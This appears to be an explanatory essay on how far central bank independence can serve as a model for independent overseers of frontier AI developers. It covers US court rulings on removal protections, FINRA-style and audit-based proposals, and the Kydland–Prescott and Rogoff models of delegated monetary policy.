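# Limits of the central bank analogy for independent frontier AI overseers

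## What central bank independence is, and what an AI overseer would do

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and sets a short-term interest rate. In nearly all large democracies, elected politicians set the central bank's purpose but let its officials decide the interest rate, even when the politicians dislike the result. This arrangement is called central bank independence. It is the best-known case of politicians giving up day-to-day control of a powerful public tool, which makes it an obvious model for an AI overseer. An AI overseer is a body, existing or proposed, with authority to examine frontier AI developers (the few companies that build the most capable AI models) and to restrict what they build or release.

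### What a central bank does

A central bank issues banknotes and the balances that commercial banks keep with it. Most of the money people spend, however, is deposits in their bank accounts. People can trust a pound in one bank to be worth a pound in another because banks will turn either into central bank money, as the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), explained in *Central bank independence*.

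The US central bank, the Federal Reserve or "Fed", influences the economy mainly by setting a short-term interest rate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Mandate*. When the Fed raises the rate, other borrowing becomes more expensive, households and firms spend less, and after a delay prices rise more slowly. Cutting the rate has the opposite effects. Economists call this management of money and interest rates monetary policy.

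Central banks also lend to banks during panics. If depositors rush to withdraw their money, a sound bank can run out of cash, and the central bank will lend it some against collateral. Sometimes the promise to lend does much to calm the panic. When US share prices fell more than 20% in a single day in 1987, the Fed issued a brief statement that it was ready to supply cash. Kohn (2026), a former vice chair of the Fed, credits that statement, along with the easier monetary policy that backed it up, with helping to steady the markets. Finally, many central banks supervise banks. The Fed oversees nearly 3,800 bank holding companies and 700 state-chartered banks, according to Brookings' *Why is the Federal Reserve independent* (2025), and shares some of that work with other agencies.

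Of these jobs, monetary policy is the one politicians usually agree not to interfere in, partly because a government that can create money will be tempted to pay its bills with it. The San Francisco Fed traces the Fed's design to a conviction that the people who control the money supply should be independent of the people who decide government spending. Bank supervision is less protected from political interference because its decisions fall on particular firms and involve more open political trade-offs.

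Elections are the other part of the reason. Lower interest rates reduce unemployment sooner than they raise prices, so a government that cuts rates before a vote gets the extra jobs first and the inflation later. Kohn recalls that Lyndon Johnson pressed Fed chair William McChesney Martin for lower rates, as Richard Nixon later pressed Arthur Burns, and adds that inflation often follows when central banks give in. Economists have a more exact version of this worry, called time inconsistency, in which promising low inflation is the best policy in advance, but keeping the promise is no longer best once people have acted on it.

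### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

"Independent" can mean two different things, which are often confused. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) distinguishes goal independence from instrument independence. A central bank has goal independence when it may choose its own final objective, for instance by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has instrument independence, now usually called operational independence, when it may choose how to reach an objective that somebody else has set. The paper's example is the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, whose goals were set in a contract with the government but which chose its own methods. A bank ordered to make the money stock grow at a given rate would have neither kind.

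The United Kingdom is a clear example of operational independence. By statute, the Bank of England must maintain price stability and, subject to that, support the government's economic policy. Reeves (2024) set out both objectives in *Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee* when she was Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister. The statute does not define "price stability"; the Treasury must do so at least once a year, as HM Treasury's *Monetary policy remit* (2025) explains. On 28 October 2026, a later Chancellor, John Healey, reconfirmed the definition as 2% annual inflation. Inflation had been 3.1% in August, Financial News reported in *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC with CPI at 3.1%* (2026).

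The Monetary Policy Committee, not Healey, decided how to respond to the gap. The Chancellor directly appoints four of its nine members, and a Treasury representative attends its meetings but has no vote. In November the committee raised its interest rate (Bank of England, *Bank rate increased to 4%*, 2026). Under Healey's letter, it may also let inflation depart from 2% for a while after a shock if bringing it back at once would make output volatile. So even a central bank with a single number for a target has to use judgement.

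The Fed has more discretion. In 1977 Congress gave it a mandate to promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates," but set no numerical targets. Since 2012 the Fed's rate-setting committee has taken stable prices to mean 2% inflation, a reading it reaffirmed in January 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) sets no such figure for employment, on the grounds that the maximum can't be measured directly and changes for reasons largely unrelated to monetary policy. When the employment and inflation goals conflict, the committee decides how to weigh them.

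That is not quite goal independence, since Congress wrote the goals and can rewrite them. Bailey's division into objective, target and operations is more useful than a simple pair. Few independent central banks set their own objective, all of them run their own operations, and practice differs over who sets the target. Britain is at the strict end, where the government sets the target. In many other countries the central bank sets the inflation target alone or jointly with the government, as the Bank of England pointed out in evidence that a parliamentary committee published on 2 December 2026, according to Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026).

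### What keeps politicians out

Independence in practice is a bundle of separate protections, and the Fed has most of them.

- Tenure: its governors serve long, staggered terms, and a president can remove them only "for cause", which generally means serious misconduct and not a disagreement over policy.
- Budget: it lives mainly on the interest from government securities that it owns, so Congress cannot starve it of funds, as the Federal Reserve itself explains.
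- Control of the instrument: its committee can change the interest rate without anyone else's signature, whereas its emergency lending powers need the Treasury secretary's approval.
- Freedom from instruction: the White House budget office, which reviews the rules of most agencies, does not review the Fed's monetary policy.

A body can have some of these and lack others. The tenure protection has become rarer. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the US Supreme Court held that presidents may fire the heads of independent agencies at will, with an exception for the Fed.

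The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Independence* (2026) attributes the Fed's independence to culture and habit as well as law, and warns that habits can change with the people in charge. No president has removed a Fed chair, though Thomas McCabe resigned as chair at President Truman's request. President Trump publicly called for the resignation of Jerome Powell, chair until May 2026, and in August 2025 tried to dismiss another governor, Lisa Cook, over an allegation of mortgage fraud that she denies. In Kohn's view, Trump was in effect attacking the norm that policy disagreement is not grounds for dismissal.

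GIS Reports' *The myths of central bank independence* argues that central bankers cannot be truly independent because politicians appoint them, and that "unaccountable" would be a better word because they face no serious penalty for missing their mandates. The point about appointments is correct but less damaging than it looks. Kohn describes appointments as the means by which elected politicians keep control over the medium and long term. On that account, independence is meant only to slow political control, so a president can change the Fed's direction over several years but not before next month's rate decision. The complaint about penalties is harder to answer, and it would apply with at least as much force to a body that could close down an AI model.

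### What AI developers hold, and what an overseer might do about it

Frontier AI developers control three things that matter here: model weights, computing power and unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored in a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Computing power comes from the large stocks of specialised chips needed to train a new model and to run many copies of a finished one at once. A developer finishes a model before selling it, and may never sell it, so for weeks or months a small number of employees can use a system whose abilities outsiders can only guess at.

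This is why people fear company insiders. A few executives or engineers could use such a model for their own purposes, such as breaking into computer systems or gaining leverage over politicians. They could also train it to favour their interests in ways its later users would not notice. If the model does work that once took hundreds of people, fewer colleagues are in a position to object or tell a journalist.

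The fear about governments is similar but older. A government that controlled the best models could watch its citizens far more closely than human officials could. It could also come to depend less on those officials, and on soldiers and police, whose willingness to refuse unlawful orders has been one of the practical limits on power. The government wouldn't have to build the models itself, since it could buy access or compel a company to provide it.

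An AI overseer might have some or all of five powers to guard against these dangers and the more ordinary one that a company releases something harmful by mistake. It could inspect a developer by entering its premises, reading its internal records and checking who is using unreleased models and for what. It could test a model for dangerous abilities. It could delay a release until the tests were finished. It could block a model's release or training. Most drastically, it could order a developer to shut down a model already in use.

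Some of these powers require much more public trust than others. A mistaken inspection wastes some of a company's time, but wrongly shutting down a model that hospitals and banks rely on does serious harm, and wrongly leaving it running may do more. The arguments for keeping politicians out of the decision and for keeping them closely involved both get stronger further down the list.

### The analogy as an argument

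People who reach for central banks as a model seldom spell out the reasoning. Set out in steps, it goes something like this:

1. Control over money is a powerful lever, with effects on everyone in the country.
2. The politicians who would otherwise hold that lever have a standing temptation to misuse it.
3. A country can give the lever to a body that those politicians cannot direct from day to day, and that body will use it for the purpose set by law.
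4. Countries that have done this have had better results than they would have had otherwise.
5. Control over frontier AI is also a powerful lever, its holders also have a standing temptation to misuse it, and a body beyond their reach could restrain them in the same way.
6. Therefore countries should give oversight of frontier AI to such a body, and can expect better results if they do.

The first four steps are about money and are mostly sound. The claim about better results still needs care, because the whole argument depends on it. According to the Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026), British inflation has averaged 2.5% since the Bank of England gained operational independence in 1997, compared with 7.3% over the previous thirty years. But much else changed at about the same time. Kohn notes that freer trade and the entry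 of large new economies into world markets helped hold prices down between roughly 1990 and 2019. Now that those forces are fading, the British record looks less impressive, with inflation above target for most of the last five years.

Comparisons between countries provide weak evidence that central bank independence lowers inflation. Debelle and Fischer found that industrial countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, but the pattern disappeared in a sample that also included developing countries. Even among industrial countries, independence might not be the cause, since a public that hates inflation will tend to get both low inflation and an independent central bank.

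They also looked at how much output countries lost while bringing inflation down. Between 1980 and 1984, the United States cut inflation by 8.8 percentage points and lost output worth about 16% of a year's GDP. Germany, whose Bundesbank was then the model of an independent central bank, lost about 21% between 1981 and 1986 for a fall of only 6 points. Debelle and Fischer accepted that economies with independent central banks do better on average, but still concluded that a central bank can be too independent. So the fourth step is probably true of inflation in rich democracies, but the evidence gives much less support to the idea that more insulation is always better, or that insulation works in every field.

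The fifth step applies the argument to AI and combines several claims in one sentence. With money, the worry is mainly about the government, but with AI it is about both companies and governments, which face different temptations. An overseer protected from ministers might still be dominated by the companies it inspects, and it might need ministers' support to stand up to them.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the economic case for an independent Fed rests on its experts having different incentives from politicians, because they do not have to win elections. The case does not depend on the experts making better decisions, though the phrase "central bank for AI" can suggest that it does. Wanting an AI overseer mainly because ministers do not understand the technology may be reasonable, but that is a different argument and needs its own evidence.

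## Proposed AI overseers and the legal limit on their independence

Most 2026 proposals for an American AI overseer would give it some independence from politicians, using different features of central bank design. On 29 June, the Supreme Court ruled out the simplest of these features, a ban on dismissing leaders without cause, for nearly every federal body except the Federal Reserve. Anyone proposing a powerful federal overseer must now accept presidential control or find a way around the ruling.

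### Commissions built like the Fed

Fred Lumiere's *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* proposes a Federal AI Safety Commission closely modeled on the Fed's board. The Senate would confirm seven members to staggered fourteen-year terms, and a president could remove them only for cause. The commission would have its own funding, certify frontier models before release, monitor new risks and publish safety assessments. The proposal is a draft that Lumiere published on a website called AIPolis, not a bill.

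Lumiere describes the commission as "one step beyond Federal Reserve independence" because Congress could not use its budget as leverage. But Congress has no such leverage over the Fed either, so the commission's budget would only be as independent as the Fed's. The commission would go further by being bipartisan, which the law does not require of the Fed's board. Another difference is that Congress gave the Fed goals and can ask how well it has met them, whereas Lumiere gives the commission a list of jobs.

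Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, proposes a looser design in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026). His commission would have perhaps five members and a chair, since a group deliberates more than a single head does. It could investigate AI companies, require reports from them, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders. Sunstein is unsure whether it should also grant licences or whether the companies should fund it.

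This commission would be less free from instruction than the Fed. In certain cases it might have to consult the secretaries of defence and state and the White House budget director, and it might generally have to weigh costs and benefits before making a rule. Sunstein sees a good argument in principle for making it independent to reduce political pressure, but notes counterarguments. In September, after the Supreme Court's ruling, he wrote that it was "unlikely (but not impossible)" that Congress had the power to make it independent.

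### A FINRA for AI

A second group of plans is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. Firms must join and fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for securities markets, supervises FINRA and can change its rules. Lawyers call this kind of body a self-regulatory organisation.

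In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Mark Thomas (2026) writes that he proposed a FINRA-style body for frontier AI in April 2026. Google published its own version in June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body and said he wanted it working by the end of the year. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised his plan.

The companies had a recent reason to want a formal regulator. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic, which temporarily disabled two of its models, and OpenAI had changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both firms thought the government had overreacted. A regulator with published rules would be more predictable, and under these plans the industry would help write those rules.

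Hassabis wants a board of independent technical experts to review models, funded by industry and overseen by the federal government. Developers would submit a model up to thirty days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They would do so voluntarily at first, and later as a condition of selling it in the United States. The proposal borrows central banking's expert board and funding outside Congress's annual budget, but not its freedom from instruction, since the federal government would oversee the body.

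Thomas goes further on tenure, proposing that board members serve staggered terms of more than four years and that only the board itself could remove them. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and each new independent member would need the support of both groups. The body would cover any developer with a model trained using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, which only a handful of models on the market had reached. Its staff would audit developers from the choice of training data onwards, and its tests would include models used only internally.

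#### The Treasury's version

Accounts differ on who would supervise the version that Treasury officials favour. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis describes a body that reports to a Treasury official, but he mentions the official in passing and gives no source. Better evidence comes from a Bloomberg report, carried by Claims Journal in July, in which people familiar with the plan said the new regulator would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, which may explain the confusion. The plan was still subject to change in July, so a later draft could have changed who supervises the body.

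Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal for a FINRA-style AI body, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Nobody had settled which tests the body would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. In early September, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) still described it as something the administration was reportedly considering.

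On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." Bessent testified to the House Financial Services Committee the next day, and members of both parties raised their anxieties about AI (Williams, 2026, *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*). By then, Trump had not adopted the Treasury's proposed plan and had publicly rejected its premise.

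### The proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts to regulate frontier AI. Gadinis reports that, separately, Senator John Thune wants an office that could block a model's release, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until a new cabinet agency is in place. Either senator's regulator would be an ordinary part of the executive branch, led by someone the president could fire at will.

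A regulator of this kind is much less independent than a central bank, because its chief answers to the president. The advantages are that voters know whom to blame for a bad decision and that the Supreme Court's ruling does not affect the design. But it offers no protection against a president who wants to favour one developer, punish another, or obtain a dangerous model for the government's own use.

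### The two rulings of 29 June 2026

In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. By statute, a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Trump alleged none of these and said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued and lost 6–3 at the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

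Chief Justice John Roberts based his argument on the opening of Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. Other officials use that power as the president's assistants, and Roberts argued that a president who could not dismiss them could not be responsible for what they did. He cited in support the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 case about a dismissed postmaster.

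*Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 ruling, had upheld the job protection of FTC commissioners on the theory that their work was partly judicial and partly legislative, and so not really executive. Chief Justice Roberts called this a fiction, or nearly one. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them, and sues in federal court, and the Court considered each of these an executive job. Roberts wrote that an agency carrying out a mandate from Congress against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it." The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's*.

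Roberts also criticized the case for independence itself, arguing that dividing power blurs responsibility, so voters do not know whom to thank or fire. He added that agencies protected from the president are still subject to politics because Congress gains influence over them instead. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent stressed that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). She also asked why agencies that influence monetary policy should be the only ones exempt from the rule.

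An AI overseer that could delay a release, block a model or order a shutdown would clearly be carrying out a mandate against private parties. Lumiere's commission would therefore almost certainly lose its protection against dismissal. The fourteen-year terms could stay, but they would only cap how long a member could serve.

#### Why the Fed escaped

The same day, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Fed governor Lisa Cook, whom Trump had tried to dismiss over alleged mortgage fraud, could stay in office while her lawsuit continues. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. The Court ruled for Cook because Trump had not given her notice of the evidence and a chance to answer it. It did not decide whether the allegation, if true, would justify removing her, but it held that "cause" sets a substantial threshold, since governors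 who could lose their jobs over any misstep would keep that in mind when they voted.

The government had not disputed that the Fed's protection was constitutional, but Justice Clarence Thomas did in his dissent. Roberts replied by citing the history of the early national banks. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816 to maintain a sound currency. Private shareholders chose most of their directors, and the president appointed only five of the Second Bank's twenty-five. Alexander Hamilton had warned that even a suspicion of political manipulation would damage such a bank's credit. Roberts concluded that the founders meant to keep monetary policy free from political interference and that the Fed continues that tradition.

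The early banks are only loosely comparable to the Fed. They escaped presidential control because they were largely private, whereas the president appoints all seven Fed governors. *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) calls Roberts's claims about the banks historically inaccurate, and *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* (Brookings) predicts that historians will be struck by how superficial they are. A ruling based on weak history can still be binding, but that weakness makes the exception more vulnerable if a future Court reconsiders it.

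Roberts limited the exception in a footnote, writing that the Court did "not suggest" that Congress could give the Fed additional regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy." The Court thus left the legality of such powers undecided. The law firm Jones Day, in *Except for Federal Reserve Board, For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies*, reads the footnote more strongly, as a statement that Congress may not grant them.

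Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, thought the Court should not have reached the constitutional question because neither side had argued it. She also asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions and an exception. She questioned whether all the Fed's existing regulatory powers have enough connection to monetary policy and, if not, whether they survive only because they already exist. She also asked whether the Fed is unique or history might justify other exceptions.

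Roberts did not answer these questions, and the last one matters most for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might look for a founding-era precedent before protecting another body. An agency that tests software has no obvious eighteenth-century precedent.

### Putting the overseer inside the Fed

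The most literal way to give an AI overseer the Fed's protection would be to make it part of the Fed. The narrow argument for this is that the Fed already supervises banks, and a model that can break into payment systems is a danger to them. But an overseer would also have to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. That power has nothing to do with interest rates, and it is the kind that Roberts's footnote leaves unprotected.

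Housing AI oversight in the Fed would also be risky for the Fed. A commentary in Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, points out that monetary policy is hard to separate from other economic regulation, and the legal status of the Fed's other functions is already unclear. If a developer challenged an order from the Fed's AI division, the case could lead the courts to re-examine bank supervision as well. Fed governors would have good reason to refuse the job, because their own protection from removal rests on a one-vote majority.

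### Making it private

Thomas responds to *Slaughter* by placing the independence in a private body's board, beyond the reach of the president's removal power. He argues that any federal supervisor is now subject to political control, so there is no point in choosing one for its formal independence. Roberts's opinion leaves some room for this approach. Roberts noted that not every organisation Congress charters holds executive power, and his examples included the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University.

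Unlike the Boy Scouts, the AI body could stop a company from selling its product. Courts limit how much binding power Congress can give private parties, a rule known as the private nondelegation doctrine. The doctrine would require a government agency to approve the AI body's rules before they took effect, and some courts have indicated that the agency must also be able to edit them. In Thomas's design, the agency would also approve the budget, hear appeals, veto board candidates and write a rule itself if the AI body failed to produce an adequate one. The president could dismiss the head of that agency at any time.

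A president could not fire the board but could frustrate most of what it did. Thomas tries to limit this by requiring the agency to give reasons, confining its edits to listed subjects and letting courts review disputes. Those rules would slow a president down and force the interference into the open. This protection has some value and resembles the Fed's, since a president can change the Fed's direction only over years. But the AI board would need outside approval for every new rule, which the Fed's rate-setting committee doesn't need for its decisions.

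Congress would also have to keep the body truly private. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose members were appointed by the SEC, as part of the government, even though by statute it was a nonprofit corporation. The more say the government has in choosing an AI body's board, the more likely courts are to subject its members to the president's removal power.

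#### The dispute over self-regulation

In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Kevin Frazier argues that the arrangement would not stay private for long. His evidence is the history of the securities industry. In the 1930s Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and rewrite the exchanges' rules, so the private bodies survived but the government increasingly decided what they did.

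A federal appeals court took a similar position in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). It found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case, because expulsion would in effect shut the firm out of the business. An AI body that could block a model would hold similar power over a developer. Close government supervision would answer the constitutional objection, but it would also bring back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Thomas's safeguards do not resolve this tradeoff, which is Frazier's strongest point.

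Frazier would split the job among several private bodies, each under an existing agency. A cybersecurity body might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and a biological risk body to the health department. The private bodies would set standards and conduct tests and audits, while a government agency would make or promptly review any decision to penalise a developer or suspend a model. This divides the work more cleanly but does little for independence, because officials whom the president controls would have the final say on every coercive decision. Developers might also seek out the most lenient body, a risk Frazier acknowledges.

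Others object to self-regulation itself. The Washington Examiner published an article that called self-regulatory organisations an "administrative state inside the administrative state," meaning that they use government power without answering to the public. A year later, it ran an article in favour of a FINRA for AI. The companies could also dominate a body they pay for. FINRA's board has twelve public governors and ten from the industry, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes a continuing concern that public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

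The council also points out that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was a national security asset. Tests of frontier models would soon produce such information. A body with early access to every developer's models would also be a prime target for spies. Any government would want to watch such a body closely, whatever its legal form.

### Private standards and auditors

Gadinis accepts that the president will control any federal regulator, and concludes that Congress should not rely on one. He thinks the companies already have many of the necessary procedures. Every major developer publishes a framework listing the capabilities that would stop a launch. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive uses since 2019, and in one of them refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras.

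The companies cannot supply an outsider to confirm that they followed their own procedures. OpenAI designed its nonprofit board as a check on its chief executive, but in Gadinis's account the board collapsed the first time it clashed with him. Gadinis therefore wants a written standard that developers must meet and a corps of auditors to verify compliance.

His model is the setting of international accounting standards. In 1973 the profession's own bodies set up a committee in London to write them, and for about 25 years its members worked part-time and kept their ties to accounting firms. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless that changed. In 2001 the standard-setters became full-time, gave up those ties and began to be paid by a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public authorities has been able to veto appointments to the board, but it cannot veto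 anything else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

That last arrangement is closer to a central bank than FINRA is, because public officials influence who sits on the board but leave its technical decisions alone. Thomas's supervisor, by contrast, would have to approve each rule.

The proposal is weakest on what happens when a developer fails its audit. Companies follow accounting standards because public authorities require them to, and the SEC's refusal to accept the early standards is central to Gadinis's own history. Some government would likewise have to recognise an AI standard and attach consequences to a failed audit. In one of his examples, Anthropic restricted its most capable model in April 2026 on its own judgement, but widened access in July only after the federal government had approved. An auditor could have checked the company's reasoning, but could not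 have given that approval in the government's place.

Gadinis and Frazier disagree over FINRA, but both would leave standards and audits to private experts. Frazier says openly that forcing a company to stop is a job for government, a point Gadinis plays down. A private auditor could make a president's decision to ignore a dangerous model much more embarrassing, but could not overrule the decision.

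### A president's promise, a state, or Congress's own inspectors

Sunstein's fallback is for the president to promise publicly not to remove commission members without cause. He acknowledges that no court would enforce this promise, but thinks it could still be important. The Fed's protection also rests partly on habit, and a public promise might start a similar one for the commission.

The best-known test of such a promise had a mixed result. In 1973 the Justice Department adopted a regulation under which it would dismiss the Watergate special prosecutor, Archibald Cox, only for extraordinary improprieties. President Nixon had Cox fired five months after his appointment. A judge ruled the firing illegal, and Cox never returned, but the public outcry forced Nixon to accept another prosecutor. A promise can therefore make an overseer politically harder to fire, but it would not bind the next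 president, and Trump's September post suggests that he would not make one.

A state could give AI overseers firmer protection from dismissal, because *Slaughter* concerns the president's power over federal officials. If its own constitution allowed it, a state could create an AI commission whose members neither the president nor the governor could dismiss at will. California has already begun to oversee AI developers. Since January 2026 it has required the largest to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within fifteen days, and Gadinis reports that it registered outside inspectors in September.

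A state commission would be vulnerable because Congress can override state law. Lumiere's framework, for instance, would replace the states' disclosure rules with a single federal standard. State inspectors would also depend on federal officials for the security clearances that the most sensitive tests require. And the commission could do little about the federal government's use of a model, which is one of the main dangers an overseer is meant to guard against.

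Roberts's opinion leaves open one more option, which the main proposals have not taken up. The Court accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and that this help can include some investigating and reporting. The Government Accountability Office is an existing example. Its head serves a fifteen-year term, and the president cannot dismiss them. A similar inspectorate could test frontier models, study what developers are doing and report to Congress.

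This would protect only inspection and testing, the two mildest of an overseer's powers. Even inspection would be awkward to enforce if a company refused to cooperate, since the Court regards suing on behalf of the United States as executive work. But much of the danger from frontier models comes from how little outsiders know about them, and an inspectorate that a president could not silence would help inform them.

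Congress can also restrain an ordinary commission without protecting its members from removal. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote. If the law also reserved seats for the minority party, the president's appointees could not act alone. Such rules are better at preventing decisions than producing them, so they would suit a commission whose main risk was likely to be acting recklessly. But a commission that needed a supermajority to block a dangerous model might fail to act in time.

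### Britain and the European Union

Britain has no equivalent of *Slaughter*. Parliament gave the Bank of England operational independence through an ordinary statute, and it could do the same for an AI overseer. But the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has still published unwelcome results. Gadinis notes that before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the institute found a "universal jailbreak," a general method of getting around the model's safeguards, and published the finding. However, no legal barrier prevents a minister from suppressing a similar finding in the future.

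The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models and fine the companies. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which gives the office some independence from those governments, but it has no comparable protection from the commissioners themselves. The European Central Bank has much stronger protection, because the treaties guarantee its independence from EU institutions as well as from governments.

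EU law has a milder limit. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's highest court has restricted how much discretion EU institutions may hand to outside bodies, so a fully independent AI agency might need careful drafting or a treaty change. Britain has no such obstacle but has still kept its AI institute inside a ministry. American constitutional law therefore cannot fully explain why governments have not given AI overseers the independence of a central bank.

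## Whether AI oversight has the commitment problem that justifies independent central banks

Governments may also have withheld that independence because they see less reason to grant it. The reason for central bank independence is that a promise of low inflation is time-inconsistent, meaning that a government that makes it may later have an incentive to break it. An independent central bank acts as a commitment device, which makes the promise hard or impossible to break. If AI oversight has no comparable problem, the best argument for copying central banks does not apply to it, and the case for making an AI overseer independent has to rest on something else.

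### Why a well-meaning government inflates

The argument goes back to Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They showed that a government that understands the economy and wants exactly what its citizens want can still do worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a fixed rule, because people plan around what they expect it to do.

Workers and employers agree wages before they know how fast prices will rise. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to the goods it produces, so firms hire more people and output rises. Expected inflation has no such effect, because wages already allow for it.

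A small example shows where this leads. Suppose society's loss in a given year is

π² + (π − πe − k)²

where π is inflation, πe is the inflation people expected, and k is the extra output the government wants. The first term means that inflation hurts, and hurts more the higher it goes. In the second, surprise inflation (π − πe) raises output, and the loss depends on how far that boost falls short of k. A benevolent government can want extra output because income taxes and unemployment benefits leave people working less than would be best for everyone, as Barro and Gordon explained in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983). Let k be 2.

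The government promises zero inflation. If people believe the promise and the government keeps it, the loss is 0 + 2² = 4. But once wages are fixed, the government's best choice is inflation of 1, which reduces the loss to 1 + 1 = 2 and makes the public better off too.

The public can do the same calculation. If people expect inflation of 1, the government's best choice becomes 1.5, and if they expect 1.5, it becomes 1.75. Expectations settle only at 2, where the government no longer gains from a further surprise. Output is then no higher than it would have been under the promise, inflation is 2, and the loss is 4 + 4 = 8. If the government suddenly delivers 0 when people expect 2, the result is a recession and a loss of 16. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), credits this reasoning with explaining why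 inflation stayed high in many countries in the 1970s while their governments kept announcing that it would fall.

Concern for its reputation might lead a government to keep its promise. In the example, breaking the promise reduces the government's loss by 2 this year. If people respond by expecting the worst for one year, its loss next year is 8 instead of 4. A government that values next year at least half as much as this one will therefore keep its promise, but one facing an election soon may not value next year that much. In Barro and Gordon's own version, the gain and the penalty are the same size, so any discounting of the future makes zero inflation unsustainable, and reputation can support only a weaker promise.

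### Rogoff's banker

Kydland and Prescott proposed simple rules that everyone could understand, not an independent central bank. They suggested that Congress might legislate the rules with a two-year delay before they took effect. The case for delegation came later, in Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), which proposed handing monetary policy to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does.

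Suppose this banker gives the output term a quarter of its proper weight. The banker is then less tempted to create surprise inflation, and expectations settle at inflation of 0.5. By society's preferences, the loss is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, nearly as low as if the promise had been kept.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Extra output | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government keeps its promise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
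| Government breaks it by surprise | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Everyone foresees the breach | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Inflation-averse banker decides | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.25 |

The drawback is that the banker responds less well to shocks. Suppose oil prices jump after people have agreed their wages, and output falls. A government with society's preferences would let inflation rise enough to offset half of the lost output. The banker would offset only a fifth, so unemployment would be higher.

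With shocks that raise or lower output by 2, the banker still does better than the government, with an average loss of about 7 compared with 10. With shocks of 5, the banker's average loss is 21.25 and the government's is 20.5, so society would do better to leave the decision to politicians. A law fixing inflation at zero whatever the shock would do worse than either, with an average loss of 29. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite extra weight on inflation.

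*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* argues that giving a central banker a well-chosen inflation target can work better than choosing a banker with the right temperament. In its example, a banker with ordinary preferences who is told to aim for inflation of −2 would deliver 0, and would still respond to shocks as society would like. This solution requires a numerical goal, which is hard to set for AI safety.

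### Whether independence lowers inflation in practice

In the best-known early tests, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) and Alesina and Summers (1993) scored central banks for independence and found that higher scores generally went with lower inflation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences took such work as support for Rogoff's prediction that delegation need not raise average unemployment.

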